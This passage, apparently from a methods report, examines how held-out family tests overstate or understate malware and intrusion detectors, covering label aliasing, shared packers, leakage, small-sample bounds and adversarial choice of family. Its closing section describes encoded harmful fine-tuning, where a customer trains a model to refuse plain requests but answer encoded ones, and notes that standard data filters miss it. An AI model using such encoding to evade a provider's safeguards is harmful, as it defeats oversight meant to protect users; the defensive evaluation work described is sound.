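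The correlation also covers only malware. A model that flagged every packed file would detect heavily packed families perfectly, and its false alarms on packed harmless programs would not affect the result. In the withheld-packer experiment, malware detection stayed above 95% for every packer, so an analysis limited to malware would have shown little wrong there either.

Dambra and colleagues add that their figure of 22% for packed programs is a lower bound, because the tools they used recognise only known packers. Some of the families that were hard to detect may have used custom packers that the tools missed.

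The researchers also checked which features the model relied on. Byte sequences accounted for 49% of the total importance on unpacked files and 62% on packed ones, while instruction sequences fell from 23% to 8%. They suggest that the signature-like byte sequences come from parts of the file that packing leaves readable or encrypts weakly. If so, these sequences may stop being useful when the packer changes.

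Held-out family tests are harder to interpret when malware families are tied to particular packers, because withholding a family may also withhold its packer. Gibert, Totosis and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection and Classification*, examined two standard malware collections. In one, 158 of the 159 samples they checked from a single family used UPX, and almost no other family did. Withholding that family therefore removes its packer from training too. In the other collection, three families had an identical file section, which the researchers attribute to a shared packer or similar tool. If one of those three is withheld, the detector can still learn its packaging from the other two.

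### Adding obfuscated files to the training data

One possible remedy is to train on more disguised files. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues tested this in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) using ERMDS, a collection of about 106,000 files that includes packed programs and programs disguised by other changes to their source code or compiled files. They trained one set of detectors on two ordinary collections, EMBER and BODMAS, and another on those two plus ERMDS. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which performed best on the researchers' own test data.

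| Test data | AUROC, trained without ERMDS | AUROC, trained with ERMDS | Detection at 1% false positives, without | Detection at 1% false positives, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as training | 0.998 | 0.998 | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| ERMDS | 0.550 | not reported | 9.4% | not reported |
| TRITIUM (threats from 2022) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| INFERNO (security testers' tools) | 0.977 | 0.984 | 86.5% | 86.2% |
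| SOREL-20M (broad collection) | 0.949 | 0.654 | 35.5% | 6.0% |

Without ERMDS in training, the detector ranked disguised malware above harmless files only slightly more often than chance (AUROC 0.55). Its F1 score on ERMDS was 0.84, but labelling every file malicious would score about the same if malware is the larger class in ERMDS. The paper's summary of the dataset seems to list harmless files as the larger class, but a detector with such a low AUROC could hardly reach that F1 if most of the files were harmless.

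The evidence that training on ERMDS helped is indirect, because Vieira and colleagues do not report the second detector's results on ERMDS alone. On a mixture of all three collections, its AUROC was 0.998. If they split the collections evenly, ERMDS supplied roughly a tenth of the files, and a detector performing at chance on those files could not have scored so high. The second detector had therefore learned to handle these kinds of disguise, though the test can't show whether it would handle others.

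On SOREL-20M, detection fell from 35.5% to 6.0% when ERMDS was added to the training data. The drop was proportionally smaller between the best detectors for this collection. The best one trained without ERMDS caught 54.6% of the malware, and the best one trained with it caught 25.4%. Results on the other two outside collections hardly changed. Vieira and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between ERMDS and the other data, which is plausible, but they did not test whether the obfuscation itself caused it. ERMDS also differs from SOREL-20M in age and in the programs it contains.

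### Separating content from form

These experiments show that a detector can fail in two ways on content in a new form. It can miss malicious content, as the classifier trained on laboratory files did with 42% of the real-world malware, or it can flag files because of their form, as the classifier that had never trained on kkrunchy did with 83% of harmless files. A detection rate measures only the first failure, and it can be high because the detector flags files for their form.

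A test needs harmless files in the same new form as the malicious ones to show whether a detector is responding to malicious content or to the form itself. A low false-positive rate on ordinary harmless files doesn't show how the detector treats the new form. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, an early example from 2018, packed its test files with UPX and ran them through two learned detectors. For one of them, MalConv, the detection rate fell only from 97.2% to 92.2%, while the false-positive rate rose from 9.3% to 31.9%.

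Commercial products have shown an extreme form of the second failure. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted packed files to six antivirus engines on VirusTotal whose makers said they used machine learning on static features. For each of the nine packers and the encryption tool, they submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs. The engines flagged between 66% and 91% of the malware, but also between 67% and 92% of the harmless programs. For every engine and every packer, the two rates were within two percentage points of each other, as they would be if the engine flagged packed files at random.

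Alkhateeb and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to tell packed files from unpacked ones and report that these networks also work on packers absent from training. The networks do not determine whether the program inside is malicious, but an antivirus product can use them to decide which files to unpack before classifying them.

Classifying packed malware after unpacking it depends on the unpacker as much as classifying image spam by its text depends on OCR. *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026) tested 14 malware classification methods before and after correcting errors in packer identification. The classifiers improved consistently once each file went to the right unpacker. An unknown packer may not have a matching unpacker, and general-purpose unpackers rely on assumptions that complex packers break, such as that the whole program will be in memory at some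 point.

An operator may still block a file for its form alone if nobody can unpack it. The harm this does depends on how many legitimate users need that form. Many need packed software, so blocking it does a lot of harm. For encoded fine-tuning data, the harm depends on how many customers have honest reasons to upload such text.

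## Why family-level scores run high, and how each cause is corrected

A held-out family test assumes that the withheld attacks are new to the detector and that nobody used them to design it. Either assumption can fail without any sign in the results. Similar attacks may remain in the training data under another family name, or a designer may have chosen the detector's features after seeing which ones worked well on the withheld family.

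Mistakes of this general kind are common. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls. Sampling bias, where the data does not represent what the detector will face, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Data snooping, where a detector benefits from information nobody would have in practice, was at least partly present in 73%. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. The review did not count faults in family splits separately, so it shows how common such mistakes are but not how much they inflate scores on withheld families.

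### One family under several names

Most malware datasets take their family names from antivirus products. Vendors follow different naming conventions and criteria (Vitale, 2025, *On Malware Diversity and Similarity*), so researchers usually reconcile the names with a tool called AVClass. It collects the labels that different products give a program, removes generic words such as "virus", discounts products that copy one another, and returns the family name with the most votes. For example, if five votes go to Sality and one to Zpevdo, AVClass labels the program Sality.

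The votes change as antivirus companies revise their detection rules. Dambra and colleagues requested new reports on 239,417 programs 54 days after they finished collecting them, and several months after the earliest ones arrived. With the new reports, AVClass assigned 9.7% of the programs to a different family. The researchers also removed names that did not seem to refer to families, such as "testsample". Together, the two steps reduced the number of families from 23,555 to 13,894 but removed only 5% of the programs. A family split based on the original labels would have treated thousands of these short-lived names as separate kinds of attack.

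Even after labels are settled, programs from one family can carry different family names. In *Family Ties*, Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues examined 79,993 programs from three collections, including the 670 families that Dambra and colleagues used for training. They grouped programs whose code and data were identical and found seven groups with more than one family name, all from the 670-family collection. Four of the groups had more than one name because the same family had been given several. Ascentive, Speedcat, Gamini and Deceptpcclean are the same family, and so are Winwrapper and Spigot. The other three groups resulted from individual labelling errors. If a researcher withheld Speedcat by name, programs from the same family would stay in the training data under the three other names.

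The count of six names out of 670 may be low, because this method finds an alias only when two names share an identical program. A comparison between collections suggests that naming disagreements are more common. Of the ten programs that appeared in two of the three collections, four had different family names. AVClass recognised only one of those four pairs of names as aliases. Vitale and colleagues did not examine the 1,500 unseen families in Dambra's main test, which differ from the training families by name but may include some of their relatives. Neither team measured how much such relatives raise the detection rate.

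Dambra and colleagues defend AVClass by arguing that a family's vote share barely correlates with how accurately a classifier can name its members. But a high vote share only shows that products give a particular program the same name. They could be just as consistent in giving its close relative a different name.

Researchers can reduce the problem by waiting until labels stop changing, merging known aliases, and grouping programs by measured similarity as well as by name. Vitale and colleagues tested 11 similarity measures.

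| What programs in a group share | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Identical code and data | 0.997 | 0.026 |
| Similar bytes across the whole file (SSDeep) | 0.967 | 0.172 |
| Matching values in the file's headers (pehash) | 0.963 | 0.230 |
| The same table of imported functions (imphash) | 0.873 | 0.321 |

Precision falls when a group mixes families, and recall falls when a family is scattered over many groups. Vitale and colleagues put precision first because an analyst who merges unrelated families will draw wrong conclusions about them. Recall matters more for a train-test split, because scattering a family can put relatives on both sides, while merging two unrelated families only puts both on the same side. Every similarity measure has low recall, so similarity can't replace family names, but a researcher can keep two programs on the same side of the split if they share a name or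 closely match each other.

Because this rule keeps each group together, it can require withholding many families at once. One SSDeep group contains 173 programs from 19 families, apparently because the same tool had turned scripts into executable files. A loose enough similarity measure would link almost every family to the others and make any split impossible.

### Material that different families share

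Correctly named families can still share parts. In the 670-family collection, Vitale and colleagues found programs from 12 families whose main part was the same harmless file, a template for building self-extracting 7-Zip archives. The malware was in the data attached to it. A detector trained on 11 of these families could catch the twelfth by recognising the template, without having learned anything about that family's behaviour. It would also tend to flag harmless archives built from the same template. Packers, installers and similar tools had produced about 45% of the programs in the three collections, so detectors have many opportunities to take this kind of shortcut.

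Attacks can also share traces of where researchers collected them. Arp and colleagues found that if researchers sample Android apps without regard to origin, most of the harmless ones are likely to come from Google Play and most of the malicious ones from Chinese app stores. To measure the effect, they built two datasets, each with 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps, which came from Chinese stores in one dataset and Google Play in the other. They trained and tested classifiers on each dataset, using two published feature sets.

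| Measure | Drebin features, malware from Chinese stores | Drebin features, malware from Google Play | Opseqs features, malware from Chinese stores | Opseqs features, malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 73.4% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 96.8% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |

A Google Play web address was among the five features that best identified harmless apps, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store. Malware on Google Play may also be harder to detect because it has already passed Google's checks, which would account for some of the drop. Withholding families, which the experiment did not do, would not have solved the problem, because a withheld family from a Chinese store would still lack the features that identify Google Play apps. The remedy is to collect harmless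 and malicious items from the same sources and to remove features that identify the source, such as network addresses. Explanation tools can help find any such features that remain.

Near-duplicates are a more direct form of overlap. Two different apps can look identical to a detector because it receives only a list of their features. This happens with new versions of an app, repackaged copies, and apps made with the same online builder. In *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024), Liu, Caragea and colleagues re-examined two studies that had split their data by date, and removed test apps whose features exactly matched those of a training app. For detectors that represent an app as a graph, they removed test apps whose learned representation was very similar to that of a training app.

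In one study, every detector did worse on average after the near-duplicates were removed, but the overall conclusions held. In the other, the team's own, performance fell in seven of eight experiments and the ranking changed. A random forest had beaten a graph neural network on the full test set, but the neural network did better without the near-duplicates.

Researchers should therefore look for duplicates after extracting the features, because that is the form of the data the detector receives. The duplicates Zaro removed at this stage made up 18% of the usable network flows, and each had the same label as its original. Only 28 further flows had features that appeared under two labels. Half of these were harmless and half were port scans, so no two attack families shared a flow. Exact copies in this dataset could have inflated scores on a random split, but they could not have put flows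 from a withheld family in the training data. Close matches between families, such as similar kinds of flooding, could still have helped the detectors.

Removing copies does not show how different the remaining attacks are, so a researcher can also measure the distance from each withheld attack to its nearest training attack and report detection rates for close and distant attacks separately. Hakim and colleagues made a simple version of this comparison by scoring phishing emails with and without another version in the training set. Distance helps describe a test, but Sarhan and colleagues' results suggest that it can't reliably predict a detection rate.

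### Errors in the dataset

Zaro's main results come from CIC-IDS2017, one of the most widely used collections of network attacks. Zaro reports that Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen found systematic errors in its flows and labels in 2021 and released a corrected version. *Error Prevalence in NIDS Datasets* (2022), by a team that included Engelen and Joosen, measured how common such errors were in this collection and its 2018 successor, and improved both. Lanvin and colleagues found that the errors substantially changed detection results.

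These errors can raise or lower a held-out family score. If some port scans are labelled as another attack, they stay in the training data when the researcher withholds port scans, and the score rises. The score falls if they are labelled as harmless, because the detector learns to ignore port scans. Errors in how software assembles packets into flows can raise the score if they alter the data for several kinds of attack in the same way. Zaro used only the corrected releases, so the study can't show which of these effects was largest in the original data.

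Even with a corrected release, researchers must still decide what counts as an attack. Some flows in the release are labeled "attempted" attacks, and Zaro counted these as harmless, as the creators of the release advised. Malware collections have similar problems. Vitale and colleagues found that 3.7% of the files in Dambra's training collection were truncated, probably because of an error during collection. They argue that such files do not belong in malware datasets because they are not working programs.

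The usual correction is to use the repaired dataset, name the version, and rerun older detectors on it before comparing their scores with new ones. Arp and colleagues also recommend checking labels by hand, at least for false alarms or a random sample. They warn against dropping test items with uncertain labels. An operator can't drop such items, and a test without them is likely to be easier.

### Families that the designer already knows

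A designer can fit a detector to a withheld family without training on it. If they try several sets of features, run the leave-one-family-out test on each, and keep the best, they have used the withheld families to choose the design. The winning score then reflects both how good the design is and how well it happens to suit those families.

Suppose a team compares 20 designs, each of which would catch 60% of attacks from new families in the long run. The measured scores vary around 60% by chance, with a standard deviation of eight points. If these variations are independent, the best score will average about 75%, even though the design with that score is no better than the others. In practice the inflation would probably be smaller, because designs tested on the same families tend to do well or badly together.

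Studies that measure this effect on withheld attack families are hard to find, but Zaro's repeated runs show how large it could be. Reporting only the random forest's best run on withheld port scans, instead of the average of all five, would have raised the score by 37 points without any change to the design.

Feature selection can have the same effect, but it is harder to notice. Dambra and colleagues extracted about 1.36 billion byte sequences from 1,000 randomly chosen programs in their 670-family collection and kept the 13,000 most informative. This did not compromise their test on the 1,500 unseen families, because the selection used no programs from those families. If they had instead withheld each of the 670 families in turn, the list could have included sequences chosen because they occurred in the withheld family. To prevent this, they would have had to repeat the selection in every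 round without that family's programs. Arp and colleagues report that researchers commonly make a similar mistake by calculating word weights or neural embeddings from the whole dataset before splitting it.

The problem also arises across teams when a public dataset has been in use for years, because its difficult attacks are well known and new methods build on what worked in earlier ones. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend testing on more recent data as well.

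To correct for reuse, a team can divide the families into two sets before designing anything:

1. Use the development families to choose features, settings and the type of detector, withholding each family in turn as often as necessary.
2. Fix the design and the rule for setting the threshold.
3. Test once on the second set, which nobody has examined, and report the result whatever it is.

If the team changes the detector in response to that result, the second set becomes development data, and the team needs new families to test any new claim. This is practical with hundreds of malware families but very difficult with six kinds of network attack. Researchers seem unsure how hard such mistakes are to avoid. Arp and colleagues surveyed 135 authors whose papers they had reviewed. Of the 49 who replied, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

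### Families that nobody could test

A test can include a family only after someone has discovered it, named it and collected enough examples. Dambra and colleagues' collection shows how few families meet these conditions.

| Stage | Programs | Families |
|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 239,417 | 23,555 |
| After updating labels and removing names that were not families | 227,296 | 13,894 |
| Families with at least 100 programs | not reported | 780 |
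| After removing unusable programs and keeping 100 per family | 67,000 | 670 |

The remaining programs are mostly well known. More than 93% were flagged by at least 20 antivirus products, and 38% had first reached VirusTotal over a year earlier. The 1,500 families in the main test came from the 13,114 with fewer than 100 programs, so even that test covers only about one in nine of the smaller families. The researchers also excluded 64-bit programs, which their system for running malware could not handle.

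They also filtered the harmless files, discarding any that more than three antivirus products had flagged, to remove borderline cases such as hacking and scanning tools. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the harmless files a detector is most likely to mistake for malware, so the measured false-positive rate may be too low.

Network data has the same problem on a smaller scale. Zaro had to leave out two attack families, Infiltration with 36 flows and Heartbleed with 11. Heartbleed attacks often look statistically normal, so they may be harder to detect than the families in the test. Small families are not always hard to detect, but Joyce and colleagues' poor results on files that antivirus products initially missed give some reason for concern.

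The best correction is to freeze the detector and its threshold, record the date, and test it on attacks that appear afterwards. The designers can't have tuned the detector to these attacks, whereas they could have tuned it to a time-ordered split of old data. The test should include programs without a family name, since calculating a detection rate requires knowing only that they are malicious. The result should remain provisional for some months while antivirus labels settle and analysts discover attacks they missed at first. Attacks that nobody ever discovers will be missing from this test, as from any other.

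### When the score is too low

Held-out family tests can also be too pessimistic. An operator facing a new kind of attack has a detector trained on all the known families, but each round of a leave-one-family-out test trains on one fewer. Losing one family out of 670 makes little difference. In Zaro's experiment, however, withholding DoS attacks removed one of six families and more than a third of the attack flows used for training. The two neural networks may therefore have scored low on DoS because of the smaller training set as well as the unfamiliar attack.

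A control run can separate the two effects. The researcher keeps the large family in training but removes an equal number of examples from the other families, then tests on new examples of the large family. If the detector catches most of them, the smaller training set probably did not cause the original failure. Grouping families by similarity, as recommended above, makes this problem worse because it withholds more data at once.

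Deliberately difficult splits, such as those Patel and colleagues built to compare detectors, also give lower scores than an operator should expect on average.

Retraining matters more, because a held-out family score describes a detector before it has trained on any examples of the new attack, and a regularly updated product may be in that state only briefly. Suppose a detector catches 40% of a new family's attacks in the first week and 95% after retraining. If the family stays active for 100 days at a steady rate, the detector catches about 91% of its attacks overall. If half of the attacks come in the first week, it catches about 68%. In both cases, the held-out score of 40% is correct for the first week but a poor estimate for the whole campaign. Retraining helps only if somebody notices and labels the missed attacks, and it doesn't protect the first victims.

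Removing near-duplicates can lower a score in a similar way. Liu and colleagues point out that a detector in use has to judge every app, including those nearly identical to ones it was trained on. They built a system that gives such an app the majority label of its matches in the training data and uses a machine-learning model for the rest. With the graph neural network as that model, the system did better on the complete test set than the random forest did, either alone or in the same kind of system. They had found the better model for unfamiliar apps by scoring without near-duplicates, but they needed the complete test set to measure how well the whole system would perform in use.

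## How much a given number of held-out families can show

Even a test free of these errors covers a limited number of families, and a researcher has to generalise from them to families that nobody has collected. How far the results generalise depends mostly on the number of families and very little on the number of examples in each.

### Why examples from one family count for less

Zaro's random forest caught 85.1% of the test flows from six withheld families, with 14,642 such flows in each run. If the flows were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 84.5% to 85.7%. An interval this narrow applies only to more traffic from the same six families in the same proportions. It is almost no help in predicting how the classifier would do on a seventh family, because most of the flows are floods, and one more flood adds no information about web attacks.

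Other fields have the same problem. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that animals from one farm tend to resemble each other, so a sample from a few farms carries less information than an equally large sample from the whole population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same point about language-model tests that ask several questions about each passage of text. On one reading test, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be from the true value.

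The usual correction replaces the number of examples with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of examples, m is the number per family, and r is the within-family correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between families. If r is 0, every family is equally easy to detect and each example counts as one observation. If r is 1, the detector catches either all or none of the examples in each family, so each family counts as one observation.

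For six families of 2,000 examples each and r = 0.5, the formula gives 12,000 / (1 + 1,999 × 0.5), or about 12. The next table shows the results for other designs.

| Families | Examples per family | Within-family correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 60 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 60 | 200 | 0.5 | 119 |

Cutting each family from 2,000 examples to 20 barely reduces the effective sample size. Spreading the same 12,000 examples over 60 families instead of six makes it ten times as large. As more examples are added to each family, the effective sample size approaches a limit equal to the number of families divided by r.

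Even a weak correlation matters when families are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that with 1,000 observations per group and a correlation of 0.01, the true standard error is 3.3 times the naive one. The spread of Zaro's six detection rates suggests much stronger correlations, roughly 0.3 for the random forest and 0.9 for XGBoost, which caught nearly everything from two families and little from the other four. Those values correspond to effective sample sizes of about 19 and 7.

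### When the detector catches every family

Suppose a detector catches all k withheld families. It might still miss some share q of the families it could meet in future. If the k families are a random sample from that population, the detector had a probability of (1 − q)^k of catching them all. A large q makes a perfect result unlikely, so a researcher can rule out every value of q for which this probability is below 5%. With 95% confidence, the share of families that the detector would miss is then at most

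1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Families tested, all caught | Upper bound on the share of families missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

For more than about 30 families, 3/k approximates the bound well. The first row applies to the detector in *Neurlux*, which caught all 346 samples of the one family its developers withheld. The bound would still be 95% with 346,000 samples, because they would all come from one family.

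The bound is higher if the detector misses any families. Missing one family out of six raises it from 39% to 58%. The Android detector in *VOLTRON* caught nothing from 7 of its 54 test families, or 13%, and the same method gives an upper bound of about 23%.

Replacing k with an effective sample size of 12 would be a mistake. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the formula for the bound needs a count of independent trials, while the effective sample size only approximates how much an average varies. Kaur recommends statistical models that represent the correlation directly.

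These bounds are also cautious. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that exact intervals of this kind are usually wider than they need to be. They prefer either a Bayesian calculation or an approximation called the Wilson interval. If every value of q is equally plausible before the test, the Bayesian bound after six catches is 35%, compared with the exact bound of 39%, so the choice of method matters much less than the number of families.

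### Deciding what counts as caught

A detector rarely catches all of a family or none of it, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off, the detection rate at which a family counts as caught. The random forest's rates on Zaro's six withheld families were 100%, 98.8%, 94.0%, 58.8%, 57.3% and 48.1%. With a cut-off of 90%, the random forest caught three of the six, and the upper bound on the share of families missed is 85%. At 50%, it caught five, and the bound is 58%. At 45%, it caught all six, and the bound is 39%. A researcher who chose the cut-off after seeing the rates could report a perfect score. The researcher therefore has to fix the cut-off in advance, along with the false-positive rate and the way of combining repeated runs. Readers also need to know the cut-off, because a detector that catches every family at a 45% cut-off may miss more than half of the attacks.

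Unclear units cause similar trouble in a report Kaur cites on Anthropic's language model Claude 2. The model produced a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, so a reader can't work out what share of the responses was harmful.

### An interval from six detection rates

Reducing each family to caught or missed throws away information. A researcher can instead treat the six rates as six observations and calculate an interval for the mean over all families of this kind:

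1. The mean of the six rates is 76.2%.
2. Their standard deviation is 23.8 points.
3. Dividing by the square root of six gives a standard error of 9.7 points.
4. For six observations, the t distribution, which allows for a standard deviation estimated from few values, gives a multiplier of 2.57 for 95% confidence. The margin is therefore 25 points.

The interval runs from 51% to 101%, capped at 100% in practice. It is about 40 times as wide as the interval calculated by treating every flow as independent.

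The calculation is crude, as the impossible upper limit of 101% shows. The t interval assumes that the values follow a bell curve, but these form two clumps, one at 94% and above and the other between 48% and 59%. For XGBoost, the interval runs from −8% to 88%. The rates are also not equally reliable, since the web-attack rate is based on 32 flows per run and the DoS rate on 5,000. They aren't fully independent either, because any two rounds of a leave-one-family-out test share most of their training families.

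More complex formulas don't remove the difficulty. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with known true values and found that standard confidence intervals were too narrow, even when they allowed for grouping. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb from the economists Cameron and Miller that corrections for grouping need about 50 groups. It also says that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%.

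Six families are more useful for comparing two detectors than for measuring how good either one is. Miller recommends comparing two systems item by item, because both tend to do badly on the same items. The random forest did at least as well as XGBoost on all six families and led by 36 points on average. The same calculation on the six differences gives an interval from 5 to 67 points, which is still very wide but excludes zero.

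### Why repeated runs don't help much

Zaro's intervals are narrower because they measure only how much the results vary when the experimenter keeps the same six families and changes the random sample of training data. For password guessing, the random forest's interval is 57.3% plus or minus 2.2 points. That is a precise estimate for password guessing on this network, but its precision doesn't depend on whether other kinds of attack can be detected.

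Zaro also gives an interval of plus or minus 7.5 points for the gap between the random forest's scores on altered and withheld attacks. The score on altered attacks hardly changed between runs, so nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the score on withheld attacks. The mean of 76% is therefore uncertain by about 7.5 points across runs, compared with 25 points across families.

Miller separates the two sources of variation for language-model tests that ask each question several times. For held-out families, the equivalent formula is

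variance of the mean = (B + W/s) / k,

where B is the variance between families, W is the variance between runs on the same family, s is the number of runs, and k is the number of families. More runs shrink W/s but leave B alone, while more families shrink both. Repeated runs are still worth doing, since they revealed how unstable the random forest's result on port scans was.

### The chance that the next attack is new

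A held-out family test estimates how often a detector would catch new families, but an operator also needs to know how often new families turn up. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, can be used for this. It estimates the chance that the next attack comes from an unseen family by dividing the number of families seen exactly once by the total number of attacks seen.

If an analyst has recorded 50 separate attacks from 14 families, and six of the families appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next attack comes from a new family is 6/50, or 12%. If the analyst removed one of the 50 attacks at random, the chance that its family would not occur among the other 49 is also 6/50, so the estimate is in effect a leave-one-out test on the analyst's records.

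If 12% of attacks come from new families and the detector misses 24% of those, about 3% of all attacks will be from new families and get through. The 12% and 24% are both rough. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is about 0.6 divided by the number of items, which for 50 attacks means a typical error of up to 11 percentage points. The 12% is also a total for all unseen families, so it doesn't show whether the records are missing one common family or hundreds of rare ones.

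The items counted must be independent draws from one unchanging source, so they can't be flows. The smallest attack family in Zaro's cleaned data has 11 flows, so no family appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. It would be zero however many kinds of attack the data's creators had left out, because each staged attack produces many flows. A zero estimate is especially misleading because a standard confidence interval then also shrinks to zero, as *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) notes. Unreliable family names make the estimate too high instead. Many of the short-lived antivirus labels that Dambra and colleagues removed probably belonged to only one program, and each of those would have counted as a family seen once.

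Very rare families are a harder problem. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the unseen share is accurate in relative terms for every possible distribution. To tell whether the chance of a new family is one in a thousand or one in a million, an analyst has to assume something about how common the unseen families are.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

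Conformal prediction sets a threshold that comes with a guarantee, without assuming a particular distribution such as a bell curve. It does assume that the families are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared was equally likely, so the next family is not systematically different from those already tested.

Exchangeability alone gives a useful result for Zaro's random forest. With six tested families and one to come, the new family is equally likely to have any rank among the seven. There is therefore a one-in-seven chance that the detector will do worse on it than on port scans, where it caught 48.1%. (This ignores small differences between the detectors in each round.)

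Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, extended conformal prediction to data in groups. One of their examples is predicting the test score of a child from a classroom that was not in the study. Adapted to a detector, their method has four steps:

1. Train the detector on some families and keep K others for setting the threshold.
2. Give each of the K families a weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its examples.
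3. Reserve the remaining 1/(K + 1) for the next family, and assume the worst, that the detector misses all of it.
4. Lower the threshold until the examples above it carry a total weight equal to the target detection rate.

If the families are exchangeable, the detector will catch an attack from a new family with at least the target probability. With six held-out families and a target of 80%, the average detection rate on the six has to reach 93.3%, because the calculation counts the new, seventh family as entirely missed. The highest possible target with six families is 6/7, or about 86%. Above that, only a threshold that flags everything keeps the guarantee. A target of 90% needs at least nine held-out families, 95% needs 19, and 99% needs 99, not counting the families used for training.

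The guarantee covers detection but not false alarms. Unlike Zaro's protocol, the conformal method fixes the detection rate and does not limit the false-positive rate, which could be high enough to make the detector useless. The guarantee is also an average over families, so a detector that caught everything from four out of every five families and nothing from the rest would meet a target of 80%.

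In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a target of 80%, the method covered 85.5% of new cases with ten groups to set the threshold, and 81.3% with 50. Without the reserved weight, it covered only 76.6% with ten groups. A version from earlier work by Dunn and colleagues, which kept one random example from each group and discarded the rest, covered 81.8% with ten groups and 80.5% with 50, though its results varied more from one simulation to the next. This coverage fits the earlier arithmetic on examples and families, although the groups had only two or five members each, so there was little to discard.

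An operator may have a few examples of a new family, as in the first days of a campaign. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses such examples and keeps the guarantee. The method requires that a group's size be unrelated to how its members behave. That is doubtful for malware, because analysts may have few samples of a family that detectors rarely catch.

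### When an opponent picks the family

All these calculations assume that future families come from the same source as the tested ones. The effective sample size and the bound for k families treat the tested families as random draws, Good-Turing assumes a source that doesn't change, and the conformal guarantee requires exchangeability. The assumption is doubtful even for ordinary malware, since researchers can only test families that someone has found and named. It fails when an opponent chooses the next family because the detector misses it.

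Suppose there are 1,000 possible families and the detector misses 20 of them (2%). A researcher tests 59 families at random. The detector has a 30% chance of catching them all. If it does, the researcher correctly reports that it misses less than 5% of families. The detector's chance of missing the next attack still depends on who picks that attack's family.

| How the next family is chosen | Chance that the detector misses it |
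|---|---|
| At random | 2% |
| By an opponent who can test up to 35 random families first | 51% |
| By an opponent who can test up to 150 random families first | 95% |
| By an opponent who already knows one of the 20 | 100% |

The detector and the test result are the same in every row. A larger test would not solve the problem. If the detector caught all 299 families in a random sample, the bound would fall to 1%, which still allows ten missed families out of 1,000, and the opponent needs only one. To rule out even one missed family, the researcher would have to test all 1,000, which requires a complete list of the possible families.

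Kaur states that, in general, a clean result on items from one source puts no limit on the failure rate for items from another, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. All the failures could be among items that the test almost never samples but an opponent almost always uses. Averages lose their meaning for the same reason. An opponent who knew the results for Zaro's six families could pick the one each classifier handled worst, so the relevant score would be 48% instead of the average of 76% for the random forest, and 4% instead of 40% for XGBoost.

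A researcher can include the opponent's choice of family in the test by asking skilled people to search for one that the detector misses. Kaur warns that each search counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. If six independent searches all fail, the bound for k = 6 applies to searches instead of families, so up to 39% of similar searches could still succeed. The result covers only opponents with about the same skill, time and access as the searchers. The same limits apply to a filter on fine-tuning data, where the customer who uploads the data also chooses the encoding.

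## Tests of fine-tuning data filters on unseen encodings

A customer could fine-tune a model on encoded harmful content so that it refuses harmful requests in plain language but answers them in the encoding. In one benchmark, a safeguard that monitors the model after fine-tuning caught at least 96.8% of harmful requests in each of three encodings it had not been trained on. A standard text filter, which could also screen the uploaded data, caught almost none of the encoded requests.

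### Where the safeguards sit

A provider can look for harmful fine-tuning at three points. It can screen the uploaded data with a fine-tuning data filter before training, test the tuned model before releasing it to the customer, and monitor requests and answers once the customer is using the model.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) lists all three as existing practice and cites 2025 publications by OpenAI and Microsoft for the first two. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, providers run classifiers on the dataset and reject it if the classifiers flag too much of its content. Both descriptions date from 2025, and providers may have changed their checks by late 2026.

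Filters that judge each example separately can miss harmful fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues collected eight kinds of harmful fine-tuning from earlier research, and basic content moderation of the data detected none of them.

### Three ways to catch an unseen encoding

A safeguard can handle encoded text in several ways, and each needs a different test. It can detect that text is encoded without determining what the text means. It can decode the text and then classify the plain-language result. It can also apply an activation probe to a model that has already learned the encoding. An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

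| Approach | What the test must withhold | Harmless text it must include |
|---|---|---|
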